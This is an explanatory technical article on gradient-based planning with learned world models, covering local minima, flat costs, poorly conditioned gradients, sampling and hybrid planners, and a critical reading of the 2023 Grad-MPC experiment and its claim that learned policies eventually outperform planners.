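# Local minima in gradient-based planning, and why learned policies can outperform planners given enough data

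## Gradient-based planning and learned policies: the basic ideas

Gradient-based planning is a way to choose actions using a learned model of the world. A neural network predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and gradient descent, the procedure also used to train neural networks, adjusts the actions until the predicted outcome is good. The main alternative is a policy, a network trained in advance to output an action directly, without a search. Which works better depends on how the planner's search runs, what it minimises, how far ahead it looks and how accurate the predictions are.

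### World models, plans and costs

In one example task, a robot uses a small pusher to move a T-shaped block on a table. A camera views the table from above, and a photograph shows where the block and the pusher should end up. Each action is a pair of numbers that sets the pusher's next movement.

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of such a scene from the current state and an action. Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1960s (Maes, Le Lidec et al., *stable-worldmodel*, 2026), but they mostly wrote them by hand, whereas a world model learns from recorded data. Its encoder compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state. Its predictor takes a latent state and an action and returns the latent state one step later. Training adjusts the predictor's weights until its output is close to the encoding of the actual next image. *DINO-WM*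 (Zhou, Pan et al., 2024) used a ready-made image encoder, kept it frozen, and trained only the predictor. Many later experiments use this model.

A plan is a sequence of actions, a₀ to a_{H−1}, chosen before the robot executes any of them, and its length H is the horizon. To find out where a plan leads, the planner feeds it through the world model one action at a time, each predicted state serving as the input for the next prediction. The resulting chain of states is a rollout:

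ẑ₀ = encoding of the current image, ẑ_{t+1} = f(ẑ_t, a_t)

The planning cost is the number the planner minimises. With a goal photograph it is usually the squared distance between the last predicted state and the encoding of that photograph:

C(a) = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

This distance is between two lists of numbers inside a network, and it need not match the physical distance on the table. When a task has rewards instead of a goal picture, the cost is the negative of the total reward the model predicts.

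### Gradient descent on the actions

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, give the algorithm in its plainest form:

1. Draw H actions at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
2. Roll the plan out through the world model.
3. Compute the cost of the final predicted state.
4. Backpropagate: work backwards through the rollout with the chain rule to find, for every number in the plan, how fast the cost would change if that number changed slightly. Together these derivatives form the gradient, ∇C(a).
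5. Move all the actions a small step against the gradient, a ← a − η∇C(a), where η sets the size of the step.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Gradient-based planning keeps the world model's weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the actions. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights and takes the actions from recorded data.

Suppose, for example, that the block sits at 0 on a line, the goal is at 3, and the model predicts that each action adds to the position. The cost of a two-action plan is then (a₀ + a₁ − 3)². At (0, 0) the cost is 9 and both derivatives are −6, so a step with η = 0.1 changes the plan to (0.6, 0.6) and lowers the cost to 3.24. The next step gives (0.96, 0.96) and a cost of about 1.17. The descent cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum here, because the cost has a single valley. A learned model of pushing and contact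 gives a far more rugged cost, and the descent may end in a local minimum, which is a plan that no small change improves even though a quite different plan is better. Planners commonly run the descent from several random plans and keep the lowest-cost result.

### Searching without gradients

Most planners for world models have used no gradients at all. The usual choice is the cross-entropy method, or CEM, which repeats four steps:

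1. Sample a batch of random plans from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Score each one by rolling it out and computing its cost.
3. Keep the best few, called the elites.
4. Refit the distribution's mean and spread to the elites, so that the next batch falls nearer to them.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is similar to CEM, but it replaces the hard cut-off with a weighted average, in which a plan's weight shrinks exponentially as its cost rises.

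Sampling is thorough but requires many rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues ran CEM with 300 plans per batch, 30 elites and 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts for one planning problem. Their gradient planner took 100 descent steps on a single plan. The gap matters more when each action has more dimensions. A 25-step plan contains 50 numbers for the pusher and 525 for a simulated humanoid with 21 joints. Each sampled plan yields only its total cost, so CEM has to infer which coordinates to change from a few hundred of these totals. A gradient planner gets a separate derivative for every coordinate from one backward pass.

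*Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti, 2020) tested this reasoning in a toy world with known dynamics, so errors in a learned model could not affect the result. A point mass had to reach a high-reward region past one soft obstacle, and each planner got 20 plans and ten rounds. As the number of action dimensions rose from 2 to 20, CEM's reward dropped markedly. Longer horizons also hurt sampling planners, according to *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026). These results are reasons to want gradient-based planning to work, but they don't show whether the nearest local minimum is a good one.

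### Replanning after every few actions

Small prediction errors add up over a rollout, so a robot that carries out a long plan without checking new observations tends to drift off course. The standard remedy is model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans H steps, executes only the first action or the first few, and then replans from the new camera image. MPC works with any of the search methods above.

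Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit of replanning with CEM. Compared with executing whole plans without correction, replanning raised the agent's success rate from 80% to 98% on a maze task, from 74% to 96% on a task with a wall, and from 86% to 90% on block pushing. Replanning more often can also lower the success rate. *LePlanner* (2026) reports that CEM succeeded in 34% of block-pushing runs when it planned from scratch after every block of actions, and in 90% when it executed five blocks of actions first. A planner's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its replanning schedule is known.

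Replanning also multiplies the computing time. A fairly modest CEM search, with 100 samples and ten rounds, took Zhou and colleagues 53 seconds on one graphics processor, and under MPC the agent repeats the search each time it replans.

### Policies, value functions and amortisation

A policy avoids the planner's repeated computation by mapping the current state, and sometimes a goal, to an action in a single pass through a network. Researchers train policies by imitation, adjusting the network until its actions match those of a recorded expert, or by reinforcement learning, adjusting it to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Reinforcement learning can use rollouts from a world model, so a policy and a planner may depend on the same predictions.

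Reinforcement learning often relies on a value function, a learned estimate of all the reward still to come from a state:

V(s_t) = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …]

Here E denotes an average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A planner can also use a value function, adding the value of the last predicted state to the reward predicted within the horizon to account for rewards beyond it.

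Learning a policy is a form of amortisation, which means doing the optimisation once, in training, so that a network can answer immediately at use. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to statistics and treats a policy as a learned prediction of the solution to a control problem. In an image-modelling example from the tutorial, a trained network produced answers to a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, whereas solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

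Training teaches a policy to give good answers on average across the situations the training covered. A planner works on the specific state and goal it is given. When a policy meets an off-distribution case, one unlike its training data, it has no further step for noticing and correcting a bad answer. Zhou and colleagues base their case for planning on this limitation. They argue that a policy must already contain the solution to every task it will face, and that nobody can train for all of them in advance. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a planner's world model is also learned from limited data, and its predictions can fail off-distribution too.

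Extra computation at decision time also does not reliably improve behaviour. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) replaced CEM with a learned network on top of an existing world model. The network matched or beat CEM in seven of eight combinations of task and test protocol, and reduced the computation needed for planning by a factor of 100 to 130. The paper leaves longer sequences of contact and higher-dimensional actions to future work, though results in those settings would be the most useful.

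The two approaches can be combined. Amos calls a method semi-amortised if it takes a network's answer and still does some optimisation of the actual objective. For example, a policy can propose a plan, which gradient descent then improves. The policy's proposal is a warm start, meaning an informed first guess used in place of random actions.

### The test tasks

Two families of simulated tasks supply most of the evidence. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, released a collection of physical control problems with a common scoring scheme. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. Some tasks have sparse rewards, which stay at 0 until the agent succeeds and so give a gradient nothing to follow in between. The suite is still a standard benchmark in 2026. These six tasks matter most here:

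| Task | What the agent must do | Numbers per action |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Swing a hanging pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it | 1 |
| Reacher | Bring the tip of a two-link arm to a target | 2 |
| Finger spin | Keep a hinged body rotating with one finger | 2 |
| Ball in cup | Swing a tethered ball into a cup (sparse reward) | 2 |
| Walker walk | Keep a two-legged body upright and moving forward | 6 |
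| Cheetah run | Run; reward rises with speed up to 10 metres per second | 6 |

In the second family, an image specifies the goal, and the score is the share of trials that reach it. Push-T is the block-pushing scene described above, and both the block and the pusher must match the target. In PointMaze, the agent applies forces to move a ball, which has inertia, to a target in a maze. Wall has two rooms separated by a wall, with one door the agent must pass through. In the common protocol that Maes and colleagues describe, the start and goal come from the same recorded trajectory, often 25 steps apart, so every goal is reachable. The training data differ in a way that matters for policies, since Zhou and colleagues used 18,500 trajectories for Push-T, made by replaying expert demonstrations with added noise, but only about 2,000 trajectories of random movement for each of the other two.

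### The 2023 claim and four possible causes

*Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) argued that pure gradient-based planning suffers from local minima, so policy networks eventually outperform it given enough training data. It added that policies are not a complete solution either, because they may fail to generalise to complex real-world tasks.

A local minimum is only one reason a planner might fall short, and a low success rate alone does not show which cause is responsible. There are four causes to distinguish.

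A search failure happens when a good plan exists and the cost would rank it first, but the planner never tries it. Getting stuck in a local minimum is a failure of this kind. A stronger search with the same cost and model would fix it.

A poor cost function ranks a bad plan above a good one even when every prediction is accurate. For example, a scene with the pusher in place but the block upside down might have an encoding closer to the goal's than a scene with the block almost in its goal pose but the pusher elsewhere. Because the error is in the scoring, a more thorough search only makes the planner more likely to choose the wrong plan.

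If the horizon is too short, it can end before a good plan shows any benefit. When the pusher must first move around to the far side of the block, a plan that ends during the detour looks worse than one that keeps the pusher still.

Model error can make a bad plan look good. For example, the model may predict that the block slides into place when the real pusher would slip past it. Search can make this worse, since a planner that minimises predicted cost tends to find plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. This is called model exploitation, and it is easy to mistake for a search getting stuck. On PointMaze, Zhou and colleagues reached the goal in 80% of trials with CEM and 22% with gradient descent, using the same world model and executing each plan without correction. Agrawal and colleagues later found that gradient descent on that task had lowered the predicted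 distance to the goal well, but the true distance in the simulator had not fallen with it. Under CEM, the two distances stayed close together.

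## How gradient descent over actions gets stuck: a wall between the agent and its goal

*Gradient-based Planning with World Models* attributes the weakness of pure gradient planners to local minima. A local minimum can appear even in a simple navigation problem with a perfect model.

An agent stands at (0, 0), and its goal is at (6, 0). A wall between them runs along x = 3 from y = −9 to y = 4, so the shorter route goes around the top end. Each action moves the agent at most 1 in any direction, and an agent pressed against the wall can slide along it. The planning cost is the straight-line distance from the plan's last position to the goal. Most planners square this distance, which doesn't change the ranking of plans.

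Suppose the search begins with a plan that heads straight for the goal. The agent reaches the wall at (3, 0) after three steps, pushes against it for the rest of the plan, and ends at distance 3 from the goal. Gradient descent is stuck here because no small change to the actions lowers this distance. Pushing slightly more or less has no effect, because the wall still stops the agent. Moving slightly upward shifts the endpoint to (3, y), at distance √(9 + y²), which is more than 3 and rises to 5 at the wall's upper corner. If the search begins with a plan that ends halfway up the wall, gradient descent moves the endpoint back down to (3, 0).

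The detour takes 5 steps to the corner at (3, 4) and 5 more to the goal. Whether it has the lower cost depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Distance left after pushing into the wall | Distance left on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

At horizon 6, pushing into the wall is the global minimum of the cost. Even a perfect search would return that plan, because the horizon is too short. At horizon 8, the detour has a lower cost and pushing is only a local minimum. Gradient descent still fails to find the detour, because the slope around the pushing plan doesn't lead toward it.

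Using the length of the remaining route as the cost would fix the problem at both horizons. The agent at (3, 0) would have 9 steps to go, and every step up the wall would reduce that number. Gradient descent would therefore move the agent towards the corner, and the local minimum would disappear. A learned value function can provide this kind of cost.

### The same trap in learned models

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) tested a very similar problem with camera images. A ball had to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room, and the planning cost was the distance between image encodings. A picture of the ball just across the wall from the goal looks much like the goal picture, so their encodings can be close even when the ball still has far to travel. CEM with this cost succeeded in 4 of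 the 23 test cases in which the wall blocked the straight path.

The researchers then trained a small network to adjust the encodings before the planner compared them. It learned mainly from the order of images in successful runs, on the assumption that later images are usually closer to success. These runs started near the goal at first and farther away in later rounds. With the same world model, starts, goals and CEM settings, the planner solved 22 of the 23 cases. Since only the cost function had changed, errors in the world model can't have been the main reason for the earlier failures. A longer horizon might also have helped, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that it enlarges the search space and gives prediction errors more time to build up.

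*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) tested the DINO-WM planner with a wall between the agent and its goal. The wall has two doors, only one of which is open in any episode, and the goal lies just beyond the wall, midway between the doors. The planner reached the goal in 19 of 50 trials. In 24 of the 31 failures, the agent ended up against the wall, directly opposite the goal. This case is unusually hard, partly because of where the goal is and partly because a model that predicts a single future tends to average the two possible ones.

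Replanning doesn't necessarily free the agent. In the wall example with horizon 6, a new detour from (3, 0) uses four steps to climb and two to approach the goal, ending at distance 3, which is no better than staying put. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) explains that if a plan depends only on the current state and the goal, an agent that returns to the same state will make much the same plan again and can loop indefinitely. The paper's remedy is to make the cost depend on where the agent has already been. It also argues that a larger search budget can help in shallow traps but doesn't remove the underlying trap. That is true at horizon 6, where the trap is the optimum, but at horizon 8 a thorough enough search would find the way out.

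Some tasks have no such trap. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient and sampling planners on the same models. On two simulated reaching tasks for a robot arm, the best planner was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the plan. According to the researchers, Adam did well there because the cost is fairly smooth and the arm can reach its goal by always moving closer. On Wall, PointMaze and Push-T, both Adam and plain gradient descent did far worse than CEM, which the researchers attribute to local minima.

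The wall example makes that explanation plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The agent replanned during an episode only in the robot-arm tasks, and replanning may have helped the gradient planners there. Agrawal and colleagues' PointMaze measurements suggest that model exploitation may also have contributed.

### Why random restarts stop helping

Running the descent from several random plans works well when a problem has few valleys. Take a single action a with the cost

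C(a) = (a² − 1)² + 0.3a

This curve has two valleys. The better one has its lowest point near a = −1.04, with a cost of −0.31, and the worse one near a = 0.96, with a cost of 0.29. The barrier between them peaks near a = 0.075. Gradient descent with small steps ends in whichever valley it starts in. A starting value drawn from a standard normal distribution falls on the better side with probability 0.53, so four random starts give a 95% chance of finding the better valley at least once.

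Suppose a plan contains ten such actions and the total cost is the sum of their separate costs. A random start puts all ten on the better side with probability 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.0018. The planner would need about 1,700 restarts for a 95% chance that at least one puts every action on the better side. With fifty actions the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴, and no practical number of restarts would help.

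Restarts can still find a fairly good plan. With ten choices, 20 restarts give roughly an 81% chance that at least one plan gets eight or more of them right. Such a plan may be enough if each good choice lowers the cost on its own, but it is of little use if one wrong turn leaves the agent on the wrong side of a wall.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which is an idealisation. If the actions were independent, a planner could optimise each one separately and would never need 1,700 restarts of the whole plan. In real tasks one decision often governs many actions, as when the agent chooses to go over the top of the wall, so there may be far fewer separate choices than actions. The choices can also depend on one another, so the planner can't always settle them one at a time. The calculation shows how quickly restarts can become inadequate, but it doesn't predict how many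 a particular robot would need.

### Flat costs and sudden jumps

Descent can also stop on a plateau, a region where the cost is flat. In block pushing, if the pusher never touches the block, changing its movement slightly still doesn't move the block, so the derivative of the block's final position with respect to every action is zero. A sparse reward has the same effect wherever all the nearby plans fail. Unlike at a local minimum, a better plan may be a short distance away, but the gradient doesn't indicate the direction.

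Image encodings can produce plateaus even when the physical distance changes steadily. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared latent and true distances for images of 7,140 pairs of positions, without any planning. The correlation was 0.67 for pairs less than 20 units apart, but below 0.13 within each distance band beyond 40 units. Between 80 and 300 units, the average latent distance changed by only about 3%. Beyond about 120 units it began to fall, so a planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) also found that latent distance increased with physical distance only near the goal.

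Sampling doesn't solve this problem, because CEM needs differences in cost to choose its elites. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) studied scenes in which actions change only a small part of the image. With ordinary training, the cost surface that CEM searched was flat, and planning succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. An extra training signal for the encoder restored a useful slope and raised the success rate to 35%. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's state solved every task outside the hardest group, so most of the tasks were possible within the allowed time.

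Hard contact causes sudden jumps in the cost. A plan that passes just above the corner of the wall and one that passes just below it can end on opposite sides of the wall, and a derivative calculated for one plan contains no information about the jump. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this by adding several obstacles to their toy world and making each one ten times stiffer. Pure gradient descent got stuck, even though the planner had the true dynamics. A hybrid that took one gradient step on each sampled plan in every round of CEM found better plans. They had shown that gradient descent copes well with a single soft obstacle, so the kind of contact matters as well as the number of dimensions.

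### Gradients that vanish or explode

Gradient descent can make very slow progress even when the cost has a single valley. Suppose each step multiplies the state by a fixed number A and then adds the action, so that s_{t+1} = As_t + a_t. After T steps the state is

s_T = A^T s₀ + A^(T−1) a₀ + A^(T−2) a₁ + … + a_{T−1}

The cost (s_T − g)², where g is the goal, is convex, which means that every local minimum is also a global one. The derivatives for the first and last actions are nevertheless very different:

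∂C/∂a₀ = 2A^(T−1)(s_T − g), ∂C/∂a_{T−1} = 2(s_T − g)

For a 50-step plan, the factor A^(T−1) is about 0.006 when A = 0.9 and about 107 when A = 1.1. With A = 0.9, the gradient for the early actions almost vanishes, so descent hardly changes them. With A = 1.1, that gradient explodes, and a step size that suits the last action would move the first one far past its target.

The difficulty is greater when a system has both kinds of behaviour. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, each controlled by its own action, and each time step multiplies one by 1.1 and the other by 0.9. Over 50 time steps, the cost curves about 12,500 times more sharply for the growing coordinate. If the step size suits that coordinate, gradient descent needs nearly 29,000 iterations to reduce the error in the other one tenfold. Because of this poor conditioning, a planner that stops after 100 iterations will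 seem stuck although its cost is still falling.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* proves a general version of the result. If a linear system stretches some direction by a factor λ greater than 1 at each time step, and the actions can push the state in that direction, then the steepest curvature grows with the horizon T at least in proportion to λ^(2(T−1)). The largest safe step size for gradient descent therefore shrinks exponentially as T grows.

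In a neural world model, a product of Jacobians takes the place of A^(T−1). A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in the current state affect the next one. Terver and colleagues argue that learned predictors usually amplify at least some differences between states. They also show how this affects prediction error. If the model amplifies differences by at most Λ at each step, and its error on a single step is at most δ, then the error after H steps is at most

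δ(Λ^H − 1)/(Λ − 1)

For Λ = 1.1 and H = 50, the bound is about 1,160 times the error of a single step. Real errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but extending the horizon is still a risky way to get past the wall, because the same amplification can destabilise the gradient and spoil the predictions. On Push-T, for example, the success rates of both CEM and gradient descent fell below 10% at 80 steps.

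Maes and colleagues warn that backpropagating through many predicted steps can cause unstable updates and trap the search in local minima. The linear example shows that poor conditioning and local minima are separate problems, though they can occur together. An unstable update might move a plan from a good valley into a worse one. Limiting the size of the gradient helps with instability, and Adam's separate step sizes can help when the derivatives differ greatly in scale. Neither gives the planner information about a better route on the other side of a barrier. That may be why Adam did so well on the reaching tasks but badly on the mazes.

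### Using samples to choose where to descend

A sampling planner can escape a local minimum because it compares plans that are far apart and doesn't depend on the slope between them. But it still has to sample a good plan and rank it highly enough to keep it. In the wall example at horizon 8, a plan scores better than pushing against the wall only if it ends less than 3 from the goal, which takes more than 7 of the detour's 10 steps. A plan that climbs to the corner and stops ends at distance 5, so it scores worse than one that runs into the wall. CEM's first elites will therefore mostly be plans that end near (3, 0), and the next batch will concentrate around them.

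The more numbers a plan contains, the harder it is to learn each one from the total cost. Suppose that every number contributes equally and linearly to the cost, and that CEM keeps the best 30 of 300 samples as elites. On average, the elites' total cost is about 1.75 standard deviations better than the batch average, but this advantage is spread over all D numbers, so each shifts in the right direction by only about 1.75/√D standard deviations. The shift is 0.25 for a 50-number plan and 0.08 for a 525-number plan. The random error in the average of 30 elites is about 0.18, more than twice the shift in the larger plan. More samples or more rounds can compensate, but they require more rollouts. A longer horizon has the same effect as a larger action, because both add numbers to the plan.

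Huang, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *CEM-GD*, used sampling to choose a valley and gradient descent to move down it. Their planner works as follows:

1. Before the first action, run CEM with a large number of samples.
2. Take the best plan, or the best few, and improve each by gradient descent. If a step would reduce the predicted reward, try a smaller one.
3. Execute the first action of the best resulting plan.
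4. Shift the remaining actions forward by one step and use them as the centre of a new, much smaller CEM search.
5. Improve the best new samples by gradient descent, execute one action, and repeat from step 4.

The researchers illustrated the method with a round obstacle placed slightly off the direct line to a goal, so that the route below it was shorter than the route above. In their examples, the planner took the longer route when it started with 50 samples and the shorter one when it started with 500. Across repeated trials, it chose the shorter route more often as the number of initial samples increased. Every later search used only 50 samples, so the initial choice of route mattered a great deal. Careful initial sampling is less likely to help if a new obstacle appears halfway through the task.

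On four control tasks with a horizon of 45, CEM-GD used 15,000 samples before the first action and 50 before each later one. It did better than CEM with 5,000 samples per action on a running robot and a humanoid. Planning time fell much less than the number of samples because gradient steps are slow. Planning one humanoid action took 2.59 seconds, compared with 3.44 for CEM. On cart-pole swing-up, CEM with 500 samples performed about as well and took 0.39 seconds, while CEM-GD took 2.18. The gradient-only planner in the comparison started from one random plan, so its erratic results don't show how well gradient descent would have done with several starts.

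Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, testing 52 trained models on 32 tasks. One planner drew extra samples, while the other spent the same nominal budget on gradient steps for its best candidates. Before the main comparison, they picked out the ten models for which gradient steps had improved the predicted cost most. Gradient steps raised the average score by 67.8 points on these ten and by 0.2 on the other 42. Nine of the ten controlled a simulated humanoid or dog, whose plans contained 63 and 114 numbers respectively. This fits the idea that gradients are most useful in high dimensions, but other features of those two bodies could also explain it. The plans were also only three steps long, with a value function covering later rewards, so the result provides little evidence about long detours.

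Gradient steps can help CEM find plans that the model scores well, but they can't correct the model's scores. Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of bad scores on walking and running tasks. They replaced the elites in CEM's first round with the plans that performed best when executed in the simulator, then let the search continue with the model's scores. The final plan improved in all 12 cases. Scoring errors in the first round had therefore made the later search fail, because CEM had stopped sampling near the better plans.

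## The 2023 Grad-MPC experiment

Engineers planned with gradients long before they had learned world models. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) traces the idea to Henry Kelley's 1960 paper *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths*. Early gradient-based planners used exact equations of motion, so they could calculate exact derivatives. By about 1990, researchers were instead backpropagating through learned approximations for tasks such as parking a vehicle (Henaff, Whitney and LeCun, 2017, *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*).

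Henaff and colleagues used gradients to plan routes through small grids with obstacles, where the agent can only move north, south, east or west. Gradient descent needs continuous numbers, so the planner treated each move as a blend of the four options and rounded it to a single move at the end. With an ordinary world model, the planner solved 26% of the 8-by-8 maps. Adding random noise to the actions during the model's training raised this to 94%. On 16-by-16 maps, the success rate rose from 8% to 66%.

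The researchers found that adding noise during training had two benefits. In a one-action example, it removed the local minima between a bad action and a good one. In the grids, it made the planner less likely to settle on blends of actions that were unlike any in the training data and for which the model predicted far too much reward. Local minima and model exploitation may therefore both have held the planner back. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate the improved planner. The policy was much faster and solved 91% of the small maps, but only 53% of the large ones.

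*Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) trained the world model to suit the planner. The planner improved a random plan by gradient descent. Training then compared the result with an expert's actions and backpropagated the difference through the whole search to adjust the encoder and the predictor. This favoured a latent space in which gradient descent toward the goal produces the expert's actions. The drawback is that training requires expert demonstrations.

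Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their hybrid of CEM and gradient steps on learned models as well as in their toy world. The hybrid earned significantly more reward than CEM on a pendulum and a running robot, but the differences on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite were not statistically significant. They didn't test gradient descent alone on a learned model.

### PlaNet with a gradient planner

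*Gradient-based Planning with World Models*, by S V, Jalagam, LeCun and Sobal, examined that case. The researchers started from PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet learns from camera images and has no policy or value function. It chooses every action by running CEM on its world model.

A single image may leave out something important, such as a cart that has rolled out of view, so PlaNet's model is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. Its latent state has two parts:

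h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), s_t ~ p(s_t | h_t)

The previous state and action fully determine the first part, h_t, which can store information over many steps. The model draws the second part, s_t, at random from a distribution that depends on h_t, which lets it represent several possible futures. Two other networks use both parts to predict the image and the reward. Training improves these predictions and pulls the state predicted without the new image toward the state inferred with it. Hafner and colleagues found that the agent didn't learn at all without the random part. They also warn that a planner can easily exploit the errors of a purely deterministic model.

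Grad-MPC, the 2023 planner, keeps this world model and replaces CEM with the following search:

1. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Roll each sequence out and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Backpropagate each total to its actions, and change the actions to increase it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans have had 40 updates.
5. Execute the first action of the plan with the highest predicted reward, then plan again.

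The objective and the update are

R(a) = r̂_{t+1} + r̂_{t+2} + … + r̂_{t+H}, a ← a + α∇R(a)

where r̂ is a predicted reward, H is the horizon and α sets the step size. The published algorithm has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would make the plans worse. A minus sign would be right for minimising the cost −R, but the accompanying text describes maximising reward, so this is almost certainly a misprint.

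The paper's general definition of planning adds a learned value for the last state, but the Grad-MPC algorithm leaves it out, so nothing that happens after the horizon affects the choice of plan. PlaNet holds each action for several simulator steps, and the number depends on the task. In Hafner and colleagues' settings, a 12-action plan covers 96 steps on cart-pole swing-up but only 24 on walker walk.

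Grad-MPC performed 40,000 rollouts per decision, each with a backward pass, whereas the original PlaNet used 10,000 rollouts and no backward passes. Grad-MPC also used 1,000 random starts, far more than most gradient planners use.

The researchers used the new planner during both training and testing. PlaNet begins with five episodes of random actions. It then alternates between updating the world model and collecting another episode, in which the planner chooses the actions and the agent adds a little noise. The planner therefore influences the data the model learns from.

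### Results after 100,000 steps

The table shows the main comparison, between Grad-MPC and three earlier agents after 100,000 simulator steps, or about 100 episodes. The Grad-MPC scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds and ten test episodes. Dreamer trains a policy on rollouts from a world model much like PlaNet's. PlaNet is the original version, which plans with CEM. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020), in the last column, trains a policy without a world model, with the additional task of matching differently cropped copies of the same images.

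| Task | Grad-MPC | Dreamer (policy) | PlaNet (CEM) | CURL (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 470 ± 55 | 326 ± 27 | 563 ± 73 | 597 ± 170 |
| Reacher | 663 ± 25 | 314 ± 155 | 82 ± 174 | 517 ± 113 |
| Finger spin | 660 ± 32 | 341 ± 70 | 560 ± 77 | 779 ± 108 |
| Walker walk | 237 ± 56 | 277 ± 12 | 221 ± 43 | 344 ± 132 |
| Cheetah run | 184 ± 81 | 235 ± 137 | 165 ± 123 | 307 ± 48 |

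Grad-MPC beat Dreamer by wide margins on the first three tasks. It trailed by 40 points on walker walk and 51 on cheetah run. Both gaps are smaller than the spread in Grad-MPC's scores, and there were only three training runs, so the gaps are weak evidence that Dreamer was better on either task.

How Grad-MPC compares with learned policies depends heavily on the policy. Grad-MPC beat one policy on three of the five tasks, but CURL had a higher average than Grad-MPC on every task except reacher. So the table doesn't show that planners generally beat policies, even with little data.

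The baseline scores also seem to come from earlier publications. Dreamer's five averages and spreads are identical to those Srinivas and colleagues published in 2020. Hansen, Wang and Su list the same averages for Dreamer, PlaNet and CURL in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), and say they took many of their baselines from older papers. Reusing published scores is common, but differences in code or evaluation may then account for part of a gap in scores. For example, PlaNet's finger spin score at 100,000 steps is 560 in the 2023 table and 136 in the 2020 one.

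### The argument from local minima

S V and colleagues don't explain why local minima should let policies overtake Grad-MPC given enough data. Presumably, more data makes the world model more accurate but doesn't make the reward easier to optimize with gradients. An agent with a perfect model can still get stuck behind a wall. The planner would then eventually stop improving while the policy kept learning.

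They suggest that Grad-MPC did well on simple tasks because the local optimum there is also the global one. Their own difficulty ratings don't fit this explanation very well. Grad-MPC had its biggest win over Dreamer on reacher, which they rate as medium, but trailed on walker walk, which they rate as easy. The number of action dimensions fits the results better, since Grad-MPC won on tasks with one or two and trailed on tasks with six. This pattern is some evidence against their claim that gradient planning scales well to high-dimensional actions, but with only five tasks it could easily be a coincidence.

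The researchers worry that because a policy stays fixed after training, a small deviation can take the agent into unfamiliar states, where further errors accumulate. This is especially harmful when only one state earns a reward, because the agent may miss it. To address this, they tested a hybrid that starts the gradient search from a policy's actions. They also proposed a hierarchy in which a policy sets subgoals simple enough for Grad-MPC to reach.

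### The missing long run

The prediction about larger amounts of data goes well beyond the experiment. Grad-MPC's learning curves stop at 150,000 steps. The graphs show Dreamer and PlaNet only as horizontal lines marking their scores at 100,000 steps, so they can't show a policy overtaking the planner as data increases.

Other results make the prediction plausible. In the 2020 scores from Srinivas and colleagues, Dreamer was ahead of PlaNet on all six tasks at 500,000 steps, scoring 897 to 351 on walker walk. When Spieler and Behnke later tested Grad-MPC, Dreamer's policy beat it on all four tasks. But PlaNet searches with CEM, which doesn't use gradients, so local minima in gradient descent can't explain why it fell behind, and policies may overtake planners for other reasons.

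### Other explanations for the low scores

The most direct evidence about the search is a small test in the paper's appendix. On three tasks, Grad-MPC earned more reward when it started from more random plans. Local minima would produce this result, but choosing the best of a larger set of plans helps even when none is stuck. If the planner also had more starts during training, it may have collected better data. The test used only one training run for each setting.

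Comparing Grad-MPC with CEM is more informative. On walker walk and cheetah run, the two tasks where Grad-MPC trailed Dreamer, CEM scored slightly lower than Grad-MPC. If a problem specific to gradient descent had held Grad-MPC back, CEM should have scored higher. CEM did better only on cart-pole swing-up, by 563 to 470, so that is the task where local minima most likely hurt Grad-MPC. But Grad-MPC still beat Dreamer's policy there by 144 points. The table therefore gives little reason to think that local minima determined which tasks the policy won.

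A short horizon doesn't explain the low scores on walker walk and cheetah run very well either. Hafner and colleagues also ran CEM in the true simulator, again with plans of 12 actions and no value function, and it scored 994 on walker walk and 656 on cheetah run. A planner can evidently do well on both tasks with a horizon that short if its predictions are right and its search is good enough.

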